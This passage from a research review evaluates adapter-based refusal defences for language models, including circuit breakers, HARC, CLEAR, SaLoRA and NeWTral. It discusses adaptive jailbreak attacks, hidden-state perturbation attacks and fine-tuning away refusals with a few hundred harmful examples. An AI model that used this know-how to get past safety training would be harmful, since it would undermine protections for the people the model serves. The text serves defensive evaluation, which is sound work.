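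In the HARC comparison on Qwen, circuit breakers and HARC followed by DPO happened to match on over-refusal, each refusing 5.7% of XSTest's prompts. Their CoCoNot rates and capability scores were also close, but the attack score was 50.9 for circuit breakers and 26.0 for the combination, so the combination was clearly better at that level of over-refusal. HARC alone had a lower attack score than both and refused fewer harmless prompts, so its advantage is clear without matching over-refusal rates.

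Matching defences on over-refusal also requires a large set of harmless prompts, because two defences tuned to the same measured rate on a few hundred prompts could still differ by several percentage points in practice.

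## Attackers who know the defence, and later changes to the model

Many of the results so far come from static attacks, which were not designed with the defence in mind. A low success rate for these attacks sets no upper limit on what an attacker who knows the defence can achieve. Defenders have run few tests in which they attack their own adapters, and those tests leave important gaps. Later changes to the model are a separate problem, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the defensive adapter or train away its effect, and an adapter trained for an ordinary task can accidentally weaken refusals.

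### Why a static score sets no upper limit

A static test reports an average over attacks that the tester picked, while an attacker needs only one that works. Let s(a) be the success rate of attack a on the defended model. If the test uses a set of attacks T, and attackers can find any attack in a larger set A, then

max s(a) over A ≥ mean s(a) over T

The inequality holds because attackers can read the same papers as everyone else, so A includes T. The test score is therefore a lower limit on what attackers can achieve.

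On Llama 3.1 8B, HARC's mean score over four attacks was 9.2, but its score against CodeAttack alone was 29.0. An attacker who had read these results would choose CodeAttack and do about three times as well as the mean, without needing a new attack.

Repeated attempts also help the attacker. If each of 300 differently worded prompts had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 1%.

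Knowing the defence can help an attacker even more. Static attacks exploit weaknesses found in other models, and the defence may have removed those. An informed attacker can look for the weaknesses that remain. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* points to earlier research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. Defences in that research looked sound until testers told the attacker how the defences worked.

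### Prompts, training services and downloaded weights

The protection an adapter gives depends on what the attacker can change. A user of a hosted chatbot can only send prompts, and the operator keeps the adapter switched on, so an attacker has to find wording that defeats it.

A customer of a fine-tuning service can change a model's weights, but only through training that the provider runs. The provider can inspect the data, restrict which weights change, and test the result before anyone uses it.

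Someone who has downloaded the model has no such restrictions. They can delete the adapter if it is a separate file, and merging it into the weights makes little difference if the base model is also public, as Llama 3.1 8B is, because they can download that instead. Adapters on open models therefore protect people who want the protection, such as a company running a chatbot for the public.

### The defenders' own tests of CLEAR and HARC

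*CLEAR* reports an exploratory test of the version trained on Gemma 2 2B. For each of 100 harmful HarmBench requests, a program searched for a change to the model's hidden states that would make a harmful reply more likely. No number in a hidden state could change by more than 0.001. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) when the program changed the embeddings, a middle layer or the final layer.

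| Model | Embeddings, ASR (%) | Middle layer, ASR (%) | Final layer, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights retrained | 47.0 | 35.0 | 22.0 |
| Always-on LoRA | 54.0 | 48.0 | 31.0 |
| CLEAR | 0.0 | 7.1 | 18.4 |

CLEAR did much better at the first two places. At the final layer, its advantage over full retraining could be due to chance.

However, CLEAR had an extra defence switched on during this test. The team recorded hidden states on harmless prompts and found the 128 directions in which they varied most, out of 2,304. While the model was running, the extra defence pulled each hidden state towards the space that those directions span:

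h′ = p + γ(h − p)

Here h is the disturbed hidden state, p is the nearest point in the harmless space, and γ is between 0.05 and 0.80. The gate sets γ, and an unusually high gate score gives a low γ, which pulls h strongly towards p. If h is (3, 4) and p is (3, 0), the result is (3, 3.2) with the weakest pull (γ = 0.80) and (3, 0.2) with the strongest (γ = 0.05).

*CLEAR* credits the adapter's conditional routing for the result, but it reports no run without the pull, so the pull may account for most of the result. It is also unclear whether the two comparison models had a similar pull. Removing most of what is unusual about a hidden state could damage harmless replies too, and the paper gives no over-refusal or capability scores with this defence on.

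The attack wasn't fully informed either. It aimed for a harmful reply, and *CLEAR* doesn't describe any attempt to keep the gate's score low, although the paper says harmful prompts with low scores can get past the adapter. Anyone who could edit hidden states on a real server could also turn the adapter off, so the attack was a stress test of the model and doesn't show how well the model resists attacks made through prompts.

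Chua and colleagues designed HARC for attackers who can only send prompts but may adapt them from one turn to the next. Their tests used fixed prompts, so they didn't cover this adaptation. They acknowledge that they didn't test HARC against attacks aimed at its mechanism, and say such tests are necessary before anyone makes strong claims about deployment.

They also say that HARC may fail when the model shows no sign of recognising harm in either the request or its own reply. CodeAttack already comes close to this, though it wasn't designed to attack HARC.

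### Later tests of circuit breakers

Outside researchers have tested circuit breakers more than most adapter defences, and the results have been worse than in the original paper. On plain HarmBench requests, the published Llama 3 8B version had an ASR of 13.4% in Yousefpour and colleagues' test and 15.5% in *CLEAR*, more than ten times the 1.2% reported in the original paper. Differences in the requests or test settings probably explain part of the gap.

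Attacks that optimise the model's input vectors also succeeded much more often against Yousefpour and colleagues' retrained circuit breaker (41.67%) than in the original test (9.6%). The different training data may explain some of the gap. The success rate of an optimised attack also depends partly on how well the tester ran the optimisation, so a low figure can mean that the search was weak.

Chua and colleagues also note, citing earlier work, that attacks spread over several turns get past even strong defences that act on hidden states.

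### Undoing a defence with more training

Chua and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker can retrain the defended model. They fine-tuned a HARC-defended Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests and replies, and measured attack success on JailbreakBench every 20 steps. After about 160 harmful examples, the model behaved like the base model again. Plain refusal training lasted about as long, while circuit breakers partly resisted the retraining up to about 400 examples. Attack success against the RepBend model stayed at zero, but that model already refused almost everything.

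They attribute HARC's fragility to the fact that it changes only a small part of the hidden state, which protects capability but leaves an attacker little to reverse. Circuit breakers change more and took longer to undo. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because plain refusal training has no such restriction and was no harder to undo than HARC.

Even 400 examples is a small obstacle for someone who has the weights. A defence against prompts that fails this test can still be useful if the operator controls all training.

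### How ordinary training can weaken refusals

A company might add its own LoRA adapter to teach a safe model about medicine or the company's products. Earlier studies found that this can make the model answer harmful requests, even when every training example is harmless. Li, Si and colleagues (2025) examined why this happens in *SaLoRA*.

They trained a simple classifier on the hidden features of Llama 2 7B to distinguish harmful requests with safe replies from harmless conversations. After ordinary LoRA training, the same classifier's accuracy was more than 10% lower at every layer. They concluded that the adapter had changed the features that normally lead to a refusal.

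They also offer a theoretical reason. Let W_s be the part of a weight matrix that responds most to harmful prompts, and G the gradient, which is the direction in which training pushes the adapter's change to that matrix. Under their assumptions,

‖W_s Gᵀ‖ > γσ

- γ is a level that the response of W_s to the harmless training prompts exceeds. It is unrelated to the γ in CLEAR's test.
- σ is the smallest singular value of the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output.

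If harmless prompts also activate W_s, training on them affects the part of the model that handles harmful ones. The size of the effect is less certain, because σ can be close to zero, in which case the inequality guarantees almost nothing.

The drop in the classifier's accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the model could no longer tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose two harmful prompts score 3 and 4, two harmless ones score 1 and 2, and the classifier labels a prompt harmful if it scores above 2.5. If training lowers every score by 2, the harmful prompts still score higher than the harmless ones, but the classifier labels all four harmless.

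*Refusal Localizes* found this pattern after a harsher kind of training, on 100 harmful examples. In 72 measurements on six models, the chance that a random harmful prompt scored above a random harmless one was between 75% and 99.5%. But with the original cut-off, accuracy was 60% or less in 49 of the 72 measurements, compared with 50% for guessing. The models had kept much of their information about harm, but it almost never led them to refuse.

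### Preserving refusals during training

SaLoRA tries to prevent the damage by restricting what a task adapter can change. It passes the adapter's output through a fixed matrix

C = I − UUᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and the columns of U are the main directions of the layer's output on harmful prompts. Li and colleagues calculate U from about 300 harmful prompts with safe replies, before training starts. C then removes anything the adapter would add along those directions.

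For example, suppose a layer's output on harmful prompts lies mainly along (1, 0). If the task adapter would add (0.6, 0.5), C sets the first number to zero, leaving (0, 0.5). This restriction makes training harder, so Li and colleagues also start the adapter from values that suit the new task.

The SaLoRA paper reports that SaLoRA kept models safer than other adapter methods did, with similar or better task results. But it doesn't guarantee refusals, because the adapter can still move a harmful prompt's hidden state in every direction SaLoRA doesn't block, and 300 prompts may miss some kinds of harm. It also works only if the person training the adapter chooses to use it.

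### Repairing an adapter after download

Someone who downloads a finished adapter can't change how its publisher trained it. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) introduced NeWTral for this case. It is a set of neural networks that convert an adapter's weights into safer ones, without using any text or training the adapter further.

To build it, they trained adapters in eight fields, including medicine, law and chemistry. Each came in two versions, one trained only on the subject and the other on the subject plus safety data. One network learned to turn the first version into the second with small changes, and another learned to change the weights more aggressively. For each matrix, a router then mixes their outputs:

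W_repaired = (1 − g) × W_small + g × W_aggressive

If the two networks give 0.8 and 0.4 for a weight and g is 0.25, the repaired weight is 0.7. CLEAR's gate computes a new g for every prompt, but this gate runs only once, before anyone uses the adapter.

The table gives results for four of the seven models, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The last column shows how many points the repair raised or lowered the score on questions about the adapter's subject.

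| Model | Subject only, ASR (%) | Subject plus safety data, ASR (%) | Repaired by NeWTral, ASR (%) | Change in subject score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.85 | 0.12 | 7.19 | −8.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 63.04 | 0.19 | 5.75 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.36 | 19.06 | 22.20 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.81 | 0.19 | 17.00 | −0.6 |

Averaged over seven models and three judges, ASR fell from about 70% to 13%. The repaired adapters lost 3.7 points on subject questions, while those repaired with the aggressive network alone lost 23.0, mostly because the models refused questions they should have answered. NeWTral also worked on 12 of 14 adapters downloaded from a public site. When Arazzi and colleagues left a field out of the training, ASR in that field was only 0.7 to 6.7 points higher, so the repair doesn't depend on training on the same subject.

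The main tests of NeWTral used base models with no refusal training, so all of the safety had to come from the adapter. The experiments therefore don't show that NeWTral restores refusals that a model has lost. The results may not carry over when a company adds a task adapter to a safety-trained chat model.

Arazzi and colleagues tested several competing repair methods on safety-trained models. SaLoRA did not lower the ASR, which was 54.48% compared with 54.14% for the untreated adapters. They had to apply SaLoRA after training, which isn't how Li and colleagues designed it, so the result is weak evidence of how it performs in normal use.

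NeWTral is meant for adapters whose publishers were careless, or left out refusals on purpose but didn't plan for the repair. Arazzi and colleagues don't claim that it works on adapters designed to survive it.

### Five checks for a defence

*Refusal Localizes* (October 2026) proposes five checks based on attempts to protect or repair models trained on harmful examples. The first is to tell the attacker about the defence.

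To find the layers where refusal seemed to break down, the team copied hidden states from the original model into the damaged one and noted where this restored refusals. They then froze every layer up to that point and repeated the training with 100 harmful examples. Refusals still fell to almost zero on all six models, because training could change the remaining layers. Protecting the layers where a behaviour breaks down may therefore not preserve it.

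A repair that removed the two strongest directions from the weight change worked better after short training, bringing refusals back to between 76% and 100% on four models. On Llama 3.1 8B, longer training weakened the repair, and when an attacker had planned for it, the repaired model refused nothing.

The second check is to test a range of attack sizes. The next table shows the share of AdvBench requests that Llama 3.1 8B refused after training on 100 examples, some of them harmful. The original model refused 92% to 96% of them. Each range covers three training runs.

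| Harmful examples out of 100 | No layers frozen (%) | First 18 layers frozen (%) | Last 18 layers frozen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–10 | 74–92 | 2–6 |
| 15 | 0–2 | 8–14 | 0–2 |
| 35 | 0–2 | 0–4 | 0–2 |

Freezing the early layers worked well against five harmful examples but poorly against 15. It could help a provider whose customer has included a few harmful examples by mistake, but a deliberate attacker would include more. Testing with only one of these numbers of examples would have made the method look either excellent or useless. CLEAR's stress test has this weakness because it used only one size of disturbance.

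The refusal figures also make freezing look somewhat worse than it was, because they count only replies with a recognisable refusal phrase. With 15 harmful examples, Llama Guard judged 42% to 66% of replies unsafe when the early layers were frozen, compared with 82% to 98% when none were.

The third check is to include harmless prompts. The repair that added a refusal direction to the hidden states of a damaged Qwen2.5 14B raised refusals of harmful requests to 98%. Without harmless prompts in the test, the repair would have looked complete, but the repaired model also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts, while the original model had refused none.

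The fourth is a matched control, a change of the same size that lacks the feature thought to matter. In the table, the matched control is freezing the last 18 layers. It gave almost no protection, so the benefit of freezing the early layers came from their position and not just from having fewer weights to train.

A control can also show that a method's explanation is wrong. One repair kept only the part of the weight change that lay along directions linked to safety training. After an attack designed to survive a different repair, this repair restored refusal rates to 94% to 98%, but shrinking the whole change by the same amount worked equally well. The chosen directions did matter after ordinary harmful training, where the repair produced refusal rates of 88% to 96%, compared with 48% to 78% for shrinking alone.

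The fifth check is whether the defender can tell when the defence has failed. The team built a detector that looked for unusual patterns in the weight change and set it to flag no more than 5% of harmless adapters. On Llama 3.1 8B, it caught only 3 of the 14 cases in which removing the two strongest directions had failed, so a provider who relied on it would have cleared the other 11 models for use.
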